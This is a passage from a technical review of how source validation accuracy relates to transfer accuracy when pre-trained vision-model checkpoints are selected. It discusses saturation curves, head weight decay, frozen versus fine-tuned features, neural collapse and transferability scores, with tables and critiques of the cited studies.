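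The string runs in straight segments between the best models, including across gaps where no model exists. A randomised classifier justifies those segments. Suppose model A scores 30% on the source and 60% on the target, and model B scores 50% and 70%. For each image, toss a fair coin and use A's answer on heads and B's on tails. The expected scores are 40% and 65%, halfway between the two points. If the coin picks A with probability $p$, the expected scores are

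$$p\,(S_A, T_A) + (1-p)\,(S_B, T_B),$$

so changing $p$ from 0 to 1 covers the whole segment. A third model with 40% source accuracy and 62% target accuracy lies below the segment, and tossing a coin between A and B would beat it.

The team left the models with the highest source accuracy out of the fit, then predicted their target accuracy. Curves fitted to the hull had about a tenth of the error of curves fitted to all the points. The hull has two drawbacks for the present question. It consists of the highest scores in a large pool, so the winner's curse biases it slightly upwards. It also describes only the best model at each source accuracy, while someone who selects on source accuracy alone could get any model in the cloud below it.

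### A power law with a floor

The fitted curve relates the two errors, where an error is 1 minus an accuracy:

$$e_T = k\,(e_S)^{\alpha} + e_{\mathrm{IR}} .$$

Here $e_T$ is the target error and $e_S$ the source error. The constant $k$ sets how strongly source error affects target error, and $\alpha$ sets how the curve bends. The irreducible error, $e_{\mathrm{IR}}$, is the target error that remains when the source error is zero. Perfect source accuracy therefore gives a target accuracy of $1 - e_{\mathrm{IR}}$, which Abnar and colleagues call the saturation value. With invented values of $k = 0.6$, $\alpha = 1.5$ and $e_{\mathrm{IR}} = 0.15$, models with source accuracies of 50%, 75% and 100% should score 63.8%, 77.5% and 85% on the target.

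A ceiling below 100% is not the same as a flat curve. The slope of target accuracy against source accuracy is

$$k\,\alpha\,(e_S)^{\alpha-1},$$

which shrinks towards zero at high source accuracy only if $\alpha$ is greater than 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the relation is a straight line that happens to end below 100%, and a better source score is worth just as much at the top as at the bottom. Only a flat curve makes source validation less useful.

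On most tasks, the fitted accuracy ceiling was considerably below 100%. Accuracy had already flattened within the measured range on UC Merced, which asks for the type of land use in an aerial image, and on a set of tissue textures from colorectal cancer. It flattened more gradually on car models and on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects. With ImageNet as the target, accuracy stayed close to a straight line when the team varied only the scale of training. The paper plots the ceilings as horizontal lines but doesn't give their values.

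Some of the ceiling could come from the target task, because no classifier can get every ambiguous image right. Abnar and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because $e_{\mathrm{IR}}$ for the same task changed with the source dataset and with the number of labelled target images. It tended to fall as the number of labelled images rose in 14 of the 16 combinations of task and source dataset that they list. Part of the ceiling therefore reflects a shortage of target labels, which choosing a different checkpoint can't fix.

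The ceilings are also long extrapolations. To test the formula, the team fitted it to models with source accuracy below 45% and checked it on models between 45% and 50%, where it predicted well. The reading at 100% lies another 50 points away. The curves

$$e_T = 0.6\,e_S + 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_T = 0.46\,e_S^{2} + 0.285$$

stay within about one point of each other for source accuracies from 20% to 50%, yet the first has a ceiling of 90% and the second of 71.5%. A check between 45% and 50% could hardly tell them apart.

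*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) shows this problem in real data. It uses the same kind of formula, a power law plus a constant, to relate a vision transformer's ImageNet error to the number of JFT images it had seen. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted the results up to 500 million images almost equally well. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 gave much better predictions beyond a billion images. The flattening that Abnar and colleagues observed is therefore much better evidence than the ceilings they projected.

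### Equal source accuracy, different transfer

To isolate the effect of scale, Abnar and colleagues trained vision transformers of four sizes on between 2% and 100% of JFT, for 7, 14 or 21 epochs. For each target task, source and target accuracy followed one curve whether model size, data or training time increased, so once source accuracy was known, these factors added little information about target accuracy. This supports selecting models by source validation accuracy when one recipe produced all the candidates, at least up to the point where the curve flattens.

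The curve still fitted some tasks much worse than others. On a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1, the error was 0.19 for ImageNet, 0.40 for Camelyon's tumour slides and 0.45 for photographs of diseased retinas.

In the full pool, which contains many recipes, models with similar source accuracy could differ widely on a target, and their order changed from one target to the next. Abnar and colleagues checked how the models on the upper hull for ImageNet scored on other tasks. Those models were close to the best available on several tasks and well below it on others, though the shortfall shrank as source accuracy rose. The team concludes that no single pre-trained checkpoint can be the best for every target.

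Kornblith and colleagues had earlier found a nearly perfect line with sixteen ImageNet networks. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the earlier study covered too narrow a range of accuracies for the bend to appear. Their own curves also bend on the log-odds scale, so the scale doesn't explain the difference. They relate the flattening to network depth. On tasks that level off early, features from a middle layer did as well as those from the last layer, or better.

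### Lower source accuracy, better transfer

The clearest conflict between source and target accuracy comes from the classification head, the last layer of the network, which turns features into a score for each source class. Transfer discards the head and keeps the rest of the network, the body.

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Training recipes normally apply the same strength throughout the network. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues varied the strength separately for the head and the body in a set of mid-sized networks trained on JFT. Strong decay on the head lowered source accuracy but raised accuracy on ImageNet with five labelled images per class. They then used 3.0 for the head and 0.03 for the body in their large models, and *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) used the same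 values.

Abnar and colleagues held the body's weight decay at 0.01, raised the head's, and examined the effect on 25 target tasks. Source accuracy improved up to a point and then fell. The best head weight decay was higher for most targets than for the source, so over some range, raising it reduced source accuracy but improved target accuracy. The effect was strongest with one labelled image per class and weaker with 20. Training for 14 epochs instead of 7 didn't change the pattern.

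The paper shows the source accuracies only as curves on a plot, but it gives numerical target scores for one network design pre-trained with two extreme settings and then fine-tuned on 1,000 images per task. The table lists eight of the 19 tasks.

| Target task | Accuracy with head decay 0 (%) | Accuracy with head decay 5.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 51 | 79 |
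| SUN397, photographs of scenes | 42 | 65 |
| Textures | 66 | 72 |
| Satellite images of land use (EuroSAT) | 94 | 95 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon) | 78 | 77 |
| Distance to a vehicle (KITTI) | 76 | 70 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 72 | 60 |
| Counting objects in generated scenes (CLEVR) | 72 | 42 |

Strong decay raised the score on eight of the 19 tasks and lowered it on ten, and the average changed by only a point or two. The gains were on photographs of objects and scenes, and the largest losses were on counting, position and distance. These are scores after fine-tuning, so updating all the weights on 1,000 images did not make up for an unsuitable pre-training setting. But both settings are extreme, and a team would normally choose one in between.

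Abnar and colleagues explain the effect as information moving from the head into the layers just below it. A head with small weights can do less to separate the source classes, so the upper layers of the body have to do more. Source accuracy falls, but transfer keeps the body and discards only the head.

The researchers support this with several measurements on the source data. As head decay rose, the head's weights shrank and the total size of the weights below it grew. The growth was in the upper layers, which also ended up further from their starting values, while the lower layers hardly changed. The researchers also measured margins. The margin of an image is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin at a layer is that difference divided by how quickly it changes as the layer's output changes, which is roughly the distance from the layer's output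 to the boundary between the two classes. As head decay rose, the margin at the layer that feeds the head rose, while the margin at the head fell.

These measurements are weaker evidence than they look. Write $h$ for the features that feed the head and $w_i$ for the head's weights for class $i$. The margin at the features is then

$$\frac{(w_i - w_j)\cdot h}{\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert} ,$$

where $i$ is the correct class and $j$ its closest rival. Halving all the head's weights and doubling all the features leaves every score unchanged, yet the margin at the features doubles. Decay that acts mainly on the head favours exactly this trade. The head could therefore shrink, and the feature margin grow, without any new information in the body. Rescaling doesn't explain why the head's own margin fell, nor is it an obvious reason for a 28-point gain on CIFAR-100.

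Two other results support the explanation more strongly. Lowering the head's learning rate, so that the head adapts more slowly than the body, had much the same effect as raising its weight decay. On several targets, accuracy held steady or rose while source accuracy fell, and the weights again shrank in the head and grew below it. The feature margin on target data also followed test accuracy closely. As head decay increased, the margin rose on ImageNet and stayed the same on the cars and on Caltech101.

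Abnar and colleagues found that the best head decay was highest for the targets most similar to the source. They measured similarity by how closely the ranking of checkpoints by target accuracy matched the ranking by source accuracy. Storing information from the head in the body helps on a similar target, but little of that information is useful for a dissimilar one. Choosing by source validation may therefore rule out the head decay a target needs, even when most models rank almost the same on source and target.

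This conflict affects the choice among runs with different head settings. It does not by itself change the order of checkpoints within a run, because they share the same setting. Weight decay also does not always create a tradeoff between source and target accuracy. In language models, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that stronger decay during pre-training improved later performance on new tasks, mostly without lowering accuracy on general benchmarks. Three of the four model configurations did best on the new tasks with the strongest decay, and their benchmark accuracy at that setting was equal to or slightly higher than with weaker decay.

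### Training length

The points in the main plots are separately trained models, so the study cannot be used to calculate a selection gap for the checkpoints of one run. The networks trained for 7, 14 and 21 epochs are not successive checkpoints either, because each network's learning rate fell steadily until the end of its own planned run. The study covers only training with labels, and Abnar and colleagues leave self-supervised pre-training to later work.

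Zhai and colleagues come closer to following a single training run. They used a learning-rate schedule that allows training to continue indefinitely, and at several points they branched off a short final phase in which the rate fell to zero. One long run therefore gave them finished models of several training lengths. The table shows results for a network with 303 million weights, trained on 30 million or 3 billion images. The scores are for frozen features with ten labelled images per class.

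| Training steps | ImageNet, 30 million source images (%) | Birds, 30 million source images (%) | ImageNet, 3 billion source images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 69.3 | 77.1 | 71.5 |
| 400,000 | 72.2 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| 1.2 million | 70.6 | 75.2 | 79.7 |
| 2 million | 68.7 | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| 4 million | 67.2 | 72.6 | 81.5 |

With 30 million images, accuracy on ImageNet, birds, pets and CIFAR-100 peaked at 400,000 steps, or about 55 passes through the data. The last model was less accurate than the model at the peak by 5.0 points on ImageNet, 6.0 on birds, 3.3 on pets and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. With 3 billion images, the same network made fewer than six passes in 4 million steps, and its ImageNet accuracy was still rising at the end.

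Alabdulmohsin and colleagues saw a similar decline when they pre-trained networks on 12 million JFT images, and they attribute it to overfitting. Overfitting usually lowers held-out source accuracy too, so choosing the checkpoint by source validation might have avoided much of this loss. The tables in *Scaling Vision Transformers* don't list source accuracy at each training length, so they show how much is lost by using the last checkpoint but not how much would be lost by using source validation. The smallest networks that Zhai and colleagues trained on 30 million images had no such decline, so the risk depends on the size of the network relative to its data.

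### Later work on levelling off

Zhai and colleagues had also seen transfer level off, this time as computing power grew. Their largest models did worse than a plain power law predicts, and their formula includes a constant for the error that remains however large the training run. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) applied the same type of formula to networks trained on images with text. The formula's first predictions of ImageNet accuracy for the three largest CLIP-type networks were 1.1 to 1.4 points too low, so accuracy was levelling off, but more slowly than the fit implied. In 2026, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* reported that the match between networks' features and recordings of brain activity also levels off with scale, at levels that depend on the type of recording.

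Results on practical image tasks are closer to the pessimistic reading. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested ImageNet networks with accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for real uses, including camera-trap and satellite images. On several, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better.

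In *BioBench*, Stevens (2025) compared 46 vision transformer checkpoints on nine ecology tasks, using frozen features. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the average ecology score, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.55. Among checkpoints above 75% on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.42, which Stevens takes as evidence that ImageNet loses its predictive power among the best models. That drop is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.42 figure runs from 0.15 to 0.65, which includes 0.55. Narrowing the range of models also lowers a correlation. Most of these checkpoints also learned from data other than ImageNet, so Stevens tested ImageNet as a general benchmark and not strictly as source data.

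A weak correlation need not mean a large selection gap. Stevens lists the top checkpoint from each of 11 model families, and SigLIP 2 has both the highest ImageNet accuracy (88.9%) and the highest average over the ecology tasks (43.5 out of 100). But BioCLIP 2, a network trained on images of living things, did better on some individual tasks despite an ImageNet accuracy of only 80.0%. It scored 51.0 to SigLIP 2's 39.0 on identifying fungi, and 73.1 to 65.2 on pressed plant specimens.

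## ImageNet checkpoints with frozen and fine-tuned features

Comparisons between separately trained networks cannot show how transfer changes during a single run. In *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) took a series of checkpoints from each run of ordinary supervised training and transferred every checkpoint twice, once with frozen features and once with fine-tuning. With frozen features, a checkpoint from the middle of training usually did best. With fine-tuning, target accuracy mostly kept rising with source accuracy, and the best checkpoint came later.

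### From small photographs to handwritten digits

In their first experiment, they trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The target was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reduced to 100 training images per digit. The checkpoint from epoch 5 transferred best with frozen features, but later checkpoints did better after fine-tuning.

The team then compared epochs 5 and 200 on all of MNIST. At epoch 5, the network scored 70.24% on CIFAR-10, and its frozen features scored 96.47% on MNIST. At epoch 200, it scored 95.32% on CIFAR-10, but its frozen features scored only 88.47% on MNIST. Selecting by source validation would choose epoch 200, which gives a selection gap of 8 points between these two checkpoints and more than triples the MNIST error rate. Fine-tuning for 50 epochs reversed the order, with 99.30% for epoch 5 and 99.46% for epoch 200.

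The 0.16-point difference after fine-tuning is 16 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, or 54 mistakes against 70. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11 images if the two networks made entirely separate mistakes, and somewhat less if they shared many. The fine-tuned result is close to a tie, and the other fine-tuning tests are stronger evidence for later checkpoints.

Fine-tuning also mattered more than the choice of checkpoint. The worse of the two fine-tuned networks beat the best frozen features by 2.8 points. Deng and colleagues argue that frozen features remain important when computing power is limited, or when someone wants to combine them with hand-designed measurements in a simple classifier that people can inspect.

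Digits look very different from the animals and vehicles the network was trained on. Deng and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks first learn simple features, such as colours and textures, which transfer most easily to other images. By epoch 5, the network may have learned enough about strokes and edges to tell digits apart without yet specialising in CIFAR-10's ten classes.

### ResNet-50 and transformers on ImageNet

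The main study used two networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 was trained for 90 epochs to 76.06% accuracy, and T2T-ViT-14, a vision transformer, was trained for 300 epochs to 81.55%. The team took ten checkpoints of T2T-ViT-14 between epoch 20 and the end of training. The nine target datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, food, aircraft, cars, birds, flowers, indoor scenes and MURA, a set of bone and joint X-rays to be classified as normal or abnormal.

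For both networks, frozen-feature accuracy generally peaked at an intermediate checkpoint. Fine-tuned accuracy tended to keep rising, though the final checkpoint was not always the best. The paper shows these curves only as plots, so it gives no exact figures for the gains on the nine targets. The team did not find the early peak for MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method.

The ResNet-50's learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 every 30 epochs. ImageNet accuracy rose from 55.1% at epoch 30 to 70.6% at epoch 40, and frozen features were also more likely to improve just after each drop, at epochs 40 and 70. On cars and birds, this gave curves with two humps. Deng and colleagues suspect that the learning rate drops caused the humps. If so, the best epoch depends on the schedule as well as on the amount of training, and an "epoch 70" rule would not apply to a run whose learning rate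 falls smoothly.

The supplement by Deng and colleagues gives exact frozen-feature scores on two more targets, a texture dataset and Caltech256, which contains images of everyday objects.

| Epoch | Learning rate | ImageNet (%) | Textures (%) | Caltech256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 70.60 | 69.36 | 79.58 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 70.44 | 69.15 | 80.06 |
| 60 | 0.01 | 70.78 | 69.36 | 79.58 |
| 70 | 0.001 | 75.63 | 70.43 | 80.92 |
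| 80 | 0.001 | 75.76 | 68.88 | 81.29 |
| 90 | 0.001 | 76.06 | 69.84 | 80.89 |

Epoch 90 has the best source validation score. The selection gap is 0.59 points on textures, where epoch 70 is best, and 0.40 points on Caltech256, where epoch 80 is best. Both are far smaller than the 8-point gap on MNIST. Part of the textures gap is probably noise, because the score there falls and then rises again between neighbouring checkpoints. On each target, epochs 40 and 60 have the same score, which may be a copying error.

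In the table, the frozen features gained little from better source accuracy. Between epochs 40 and 90, ImageNet accuracy rose by 5.5 points, while texture accuracy rose by 0.5 and Caltech256 accuracy by 1.3.

Early stopping could also have ended this training run too soon. ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.60% at epoch 40 to 70.44% at epoch 50. Judging by the scores at every tenth epoch, a rule with ten epochs of patience would have stopped at epoch 50 and returned to the epoch 40 checkpoint. It would have missed the later drop in learning rate, which added five points on ImageNet and more than a point on Caltech256.

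The supplement also reports results for a Swin-T on five targets with frozen features over its last 60 epochs of training. Swin-T is a transformer that combines information within small windows of the image. The last column is the unweighted average of the five target scores.

| Epoch | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Textures (%) | Flowers (%) | Aircraft (%) | Indoor scenes (%) | Target average (%) |
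|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 79.89 | 74.95 | 68.99 | 86.39 | 44.47 | 79.81 | 70.9 |
| 250 | 80.20 | 75.72 | 68.46 | 86.24 | 45.47 | 79.28 | 71.0 |
| 260 | 80.51 | 75.30 | 68.51 | 85.95 | 43.97 | 80.31 | 70.8 |
| 270 | 80.88 | 75.02 | 68.88 | 85.93 | 45.92 | 81.76 | 71.5 |
| 280 | 81.00 | 75.43 | 68.83 | 85.75 | 44.69 | 80.19 | 71.0 |
| 290 | 81.10 | 75.33 | 68.88 | 86.37 | 45.53 | 81.26 | 71.5 |
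| 300 | 81.21 | 75.58 | 68.46 | 85.61 | 43.94 | 80.04 | 70.7 |

ImageNet accuracy rose at every step, so selecting by source validation gives epoch 300. That checkpoint's selection gap ranges from 0.14 points on CIFAR-100 to 1.98 on aircraft and averages 1.0.

The evidence that the best frozen features come before the end of training is weaker than Deng and colleagues suggest when they treat it as clear confirmation. The aircraft scores alternate up and down at every checkpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points. If all seven checkpoints were equally good and the scores differed only by noise of that size, we would expect the highest to be about 1.1 points above their average, which it is. So the winner's curse could explain the entire aircraft peak. However, epoch 300 has the lowest average and is lowest or joint lowest on three of the five targets, which would rarely happen by chance.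 A small decline at the very end is plausible, but the table does not show a peak at any particular epoch.

Another doubt is that, for most targets, the team trained every new classifier with the same learning rate for 6,000 steps. The scale of a network's features can change during pre-training, so a setting that suits one checkpoint may leave the classifier for another short of its best score.

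### Splitting the features by singular values

A better set of frozen features would seem to be a better starting point for fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues looked for the reason why it was not, using the features just before the classification layer. Put the features of $b$ target images into a matrix $F$, with one row for each image and one column for each of the $d$ features. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

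$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_K \ge 0 .$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in feature space, that is, a fixed weighting of the $d$ features. Each $u_i$ lists how strongly the pattern is present in each image, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the pattern's overall size. The team then took the smallest $k$ for which

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i \;\ge\; 0.8 \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sigma_i .$$

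The first $k$ patterns form the main part, $F_m$, and the rest form the residual, $F_r$, so $F = F_m + F_r$. For example, if the singular values are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, they sum to 16 and the threshold is 12.8. The first two sum to 12 and the first three to 14, so $k = 3$. The residual is usually smaller than "the last 20%" suggests, because the total variation of the features depends on the squares of the singular values. In this example, the residual holds 2/86 of the variation, or about 2%.

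They then trained a new classifier on each part separately for 50 epochs, both before and after fine-tuning, using the CIFAR-10 network and the MNIST digits.

| Checkpoint and use | Whole features (%) | Main part only (%) | Residual only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 5, frozen | 96.47 | 88.24 | 55.45 |
| Epoch 200, frozen | 88.47 | 58.74 | 71.28 |
| Epoch 5, fine-tuned | 99.30 | 99.26 | 27.77 |
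| Epoch 200, fine-tuned | 99.46 | 99.08 | 54.69 |

With frozen features, the early checkpoint does better because of its main part, which is 29.5 points better than the main part at epoch 200. As training on CIFAR-10 continued, the main part became less useful for digits and the residual more useful, and the checkpoints in between showed the same trends. After fine-tuning, the two main parts are almost equally good, but the later checkpoint's residual is still much better, so Deng and colleagues attribute that checkpoint's lead to its residual. Adding the residual to the main part raises accuracy by 0.38 points in the later network and by only 0.04 in the early one.

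The explanation is convincing for frozen features. The strongest patterns in a network trained to the end on CIFAR-10 presumably separate trucks from frogs, but they don't necessarily separate a 4 from a 9. At epoch 200, the weak patterns classify digits better than the strong ones.

The account of fine-tuning is less secure because it rests on two checkpoints and a difference of 16 test images. The classifiers also measure what each part contains at the end, which does not show that the residual caused the better result. A direct test would remove the residual before fine-tuning and check whether the later checkpoint lost its lead. Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed suppressing the small components during fine-tuning, arguing that they hinder transfer. Deng and colleagues agree that these components are hard to transfer, but found them useful in the end.

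Deng and colleagues point out a result they cannot explain. During fine-tuning, the main part of the later network, which started out worse, improved by 40.34 points, while that of the early network improved by only 11.02. Splitting the last layer's features cannot explain why the later network improved so much faster. The speed of improvement probably depends on the earlier layers too.

They also suggest interpreting the parts by frequency, with the main part holding coarse visual information that networks learn first and the residual holding fine detail. But a singular value measures how much the features vary in one direction, not how coarse the image content is. Without a test connecting the two, this interpretation remains an analogy.

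### When the features of a class bunch together

Neural collapse may also explain the decline of frozen features. Late in training on labelled images, the last-layer features of all training images in a class converge around a single point, and the differences within the class disappear. These differences do not help to separate the source classes, but a new task may need them, for example to tell terriers from spaniels when the source data labels both as dogs.

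*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that checkpoints with more neural collapse on the training data transferred worse to MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) cites several studies in which networks with more diverse last-layer features transferred better and describes a tradeoff between source accuracy and transfer.

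Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue the opposite. In their theory and experiments, the collapse extends to new images and new classes, so images of an unseen class also form a tight cluster. A few labelled examples are then enough to locate the cluster, which would make a fully trained network better for few-shot transfer.

Both can be right if the targets differ. A network trained on many classes may well place images of an unfamiliar animal in a tight, separate cluster, because the features that separate the known animals also describe the new one. Handwritten digits share little with the source classes, so the same features may scatter them or make them overlap. This would fit the results of Deng and colleagues, who found a much larger gap on MNIST than on textures or everyday objects. It remains a conjecture, because no experiment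 here varies the distance between source and target while holding everything else fixed.

### Fine-tuned accuracy during a source plateau

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 from successive checkpoints of an ImageNet run. The network had no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs during training. The target data came from DomainNet, which has 345 classes of objects in several visual styles. The researchers used its real photographs, clip art and quick hand drawings, with 50,000 training images of each.

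ImageNet accuracy jumped when the learning rate dropped at epochs 30 and 60, but fine-tuned accuracy did not. Checkpoints 29, 30 and 31 were about equally good starting points for fine-tuning, as were checkpoints 59, 60 and 61. Fine-tuned accuracy improved during the long stretches when ImageNet accuracy was nearly flat. For real photographs and clip art, checkpoints 29 and 59, from the ends of those stretches, gave significantly better fine-tuned networks than earlier checkpoints did.

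Here source accuracy is misleading in the opposite way from Deng's frozen features. Fine-tuned accuracy on the target kept improving while source accuracy was flat, so stopping at the start of a plateau would have given lower target accuracy. Over the whole run, choosing the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy does little harm, because the highest source scores come late, when the fine-tuned results are also good.

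A learning-rate drop quickly improves the network as it stands, and Deng and colleagues often saw frozen features improve after one. Fine-tuning changes the weights again, with its own learning rate, and could produce much the same result whether or not the drop had happened. This would explain why the ImageNet score and the frozen features respond to the drops while the fine-tuned accuracy does not, though neither team tested this explanation directly.

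Pre-training helped much less overall on the hand drawings, where fine-tuned accuracy levelled off at about checkpoint 10. For photographs and clip art, final accuracy rose until checkpoint 60, but learning speed, measured as average training accuracy over 100 epochs of fine-tuning, began to level off around checkpoint 10. A trial of only a few fine-tuning epochs could therefore miss the benefit of a later checkpoint.

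Neyshabur and colleagues explain the levelling off by the shape of the loss. Take two trained networks with weights $\Theta$ and $\tilde\Theta$, and evaluate the networks in between,

$$\Theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta + \lambda\,\tilde\Theta, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

Two networks lie in the same basin, a region of weights with similarly low loss, if accuracy does not fall sharply anywhere on the path between their weights. A sharp fall means a barrier separates them. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights had no barrier between them, but two trained from random weights did, even if they started from identical ones. On this account, early checkpoints lie outside the basin where the finished network ends up. Once pre-training reaches that basin, fine-tuning from any later checkpoint ends in the same region, and further pre-training adds little.

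*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) offers some recent support for the idea of a basin. It pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, or the other way round, and slightly disturbed the weights to see how far the result would move. Fine-tuning was much more stable from later checkpoints, with almost no barrier after long pre-training. The experiment measured stability, not accuracy, so it doesn't show which checkpoint is best.

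### How often the last checkpoint is not the best

Li and colleagues report the exact fine-tuned accuracies that are missing from the plots. They trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on three source datasets: ImageNet, iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and Places365 (photographs of scenes). They kept four checkpoints from each run, including the final one. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on four target datasets, trying 48 combinations of learning rate and training length and keeping the best test score.

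The table gives the last checkpoint's selection gap in points, calculated from those accuracies. A zero means the last checkpoint was the best of the four.

| Target | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, iNaturalist | ResNet-50, Places | ResNet-101, ImageNet | ResNet-101, iNaturalist | ResNet-101, Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech101) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
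| Flowers | 0 | 0.18 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon) | 0.87 | 2.37 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The last checkpoint was the best in only 8 of the 24 cases, but it trailed the best by an average of just 0.43 points. Many of the small gaps could be noise. On the flowers dataset, which has 6,149 test images, one score has a standard error of about 0.35 points. The search over 48 settings also used the test images, so every score is somewhat too high.

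On the tumour slides, the last checkpoint was never the best, whatever the source or network. The standard error there is only about 0.2 points, with 32,768 test images. For the ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist, fine-tuned accuracy fell from 86.12% at the second checkpoint to 83.75% at the end. For both networks trained on Places, the first checkpoint was the best. But on scenes, the last checkpoint was always the best or within 0.02 points of it.

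Tissue slides look less like any of the sources than scene photographs do, so the pattern fits the idea that late training helps on similar targets and can hurt on distant ones. Fine-tuning tends to work better from later checkpoints on natural images, but medical images may be an exception. Stopping early for safety would still be a mistake on most targets. On flowers, for example, the first ImageNet checkpoint of the ResNet-50 scored 88.8%, and the last scored 93.6%.

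### Transferability scores

Fine-tuning every checkpoint is expensive, so several research groups have devised transferability scores, which estimate from a network's outputs on labelled target images how well it will transfer. Deng and colleagues tested three on the checkpoints of their runs. LogME scores how well the frozen features correspond to the target labels. NCE measures how far the source labels determine the target labels. LEEP makes a similar comparison with the network's own predicted probabilities, in three steps:

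1. Run each target training image $x$ through the network with its original source classifier, and record the probability $\theta(x)_z$ of each source class $z$.
2. Add up these probabilities over the images of each target class $y$ to estimate $\hat P(y \mid z)$, how likely target class $y$ is when the network sees source class $z$.
3. Predict the target class of each image by combining the two, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

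$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log \sum_{z}\hat P(y_j \mid z)\,\theta(x_j)_z .$$

Suppose a network has only two output classes, "cat" and "truck", and the target images are half lions and half buses. If it gives every lion 90% "cat" and every bus 90% "truck", then $\hat P(\text{lion}\mid\text{cat})$ is 0.9. A lion gets a probability of $0.9\times0.9 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.82$, and the score is $\ln 0.82 = -0.20$. A network that gave every image 50% "cat" and 50% "truck" would score $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$.

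Among checkpoints from a single run, the scores often correlated poorly with fine-tuned accuracy. LogME ranked the checkpoints well for aircraft and flowers but less well for CIFAR-10, while LEEP and NCE failed. In the first version of the paper, LogME was inversely correlated with accuracy on CIFAR-100 for both frozen features and fine-tuning, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest score would have been worse than choosing at random.

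The reversal explains some of this failure. LogME scores the frozen features, and no measure of frozen features can pick both the best frozen features and the best fine-tuned network if they come from different epochs. But the reversal does not explain why LogME also misranked the frozen features on CIFAR-100. LEEP has a further problem because it depends on the source classifier. Li and colleagues point out that such classifiers are often overconfident, and their confidence may change during training for reasons unrelated to the target.

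Li and colleagues judged scores of this kind more favourably. For their 12 ResNet-50 checkpoints, they compared each method's ranking with the ranking by fine-tuned accuracy, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when every pair of checkpoints is in the right order and 0 when equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order. Ranking by the accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features gave a $\tau$ of 0.69, LEEP gave 0.55, and their own variant, NLEEP, gave 0.67. NLEEP replaces the source classes with clusters found in the target features, so it needs no source classifier and also works for self-supervised networks.

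The 12 checkpoints came from three source datasets, however, so 48 of the 66 pairs compare networks trained on different sources, and only 18 compare two checkpoints of the same run. If the accuracies from different sources never overlapped, a method that always ordered the sources correctly but ordered the checkpoints within each run at random would average a $\tau$ of $48/66$, or 0.73. The accuracies do overlap on some targets, but a $\tau$ of 0.69 is still compatible with an almost random order within each run, and the order within a run is what Deng and colleagues tested. A few weak models in a sample can inflate $R^2$ in the same way, by widening the range of accuracies.

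NLEEP's result is harder to dismiss because it picked the best of the 12 checkpoints for all four targets, and for flowers and tumour slides the best was not the last checkpoint of its run. With the ResNet-101 checkpoints, it picked the best for three of the four targets. Eight attempts are too few to be conclusive, and Deng and colleagues did not test NLEEP, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

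### Newer evidence

There seems to be no direct replication from 2025 or 2026 of Deng and colleagues' design, which compares frozen and fine-tuned results from the same ImageNet checkpoints. A ConvNeXt training run tested on eight shifted datasets comes closest for frozen features. Newer work on fine-tuning from different checkpoints mostly covers language models, where the trend can be the opposite. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pre-training can lower performance after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and after fine-tuning on images with text. It attributes this to the weights becoming more sensitive to later changes as pre-training goes on. *The Butterfly Effect*, however, found that fine-tuning became more stable with longer pre-training in its small image networks, so the sensitivity may depend on the kind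 of model or on how long it trains.

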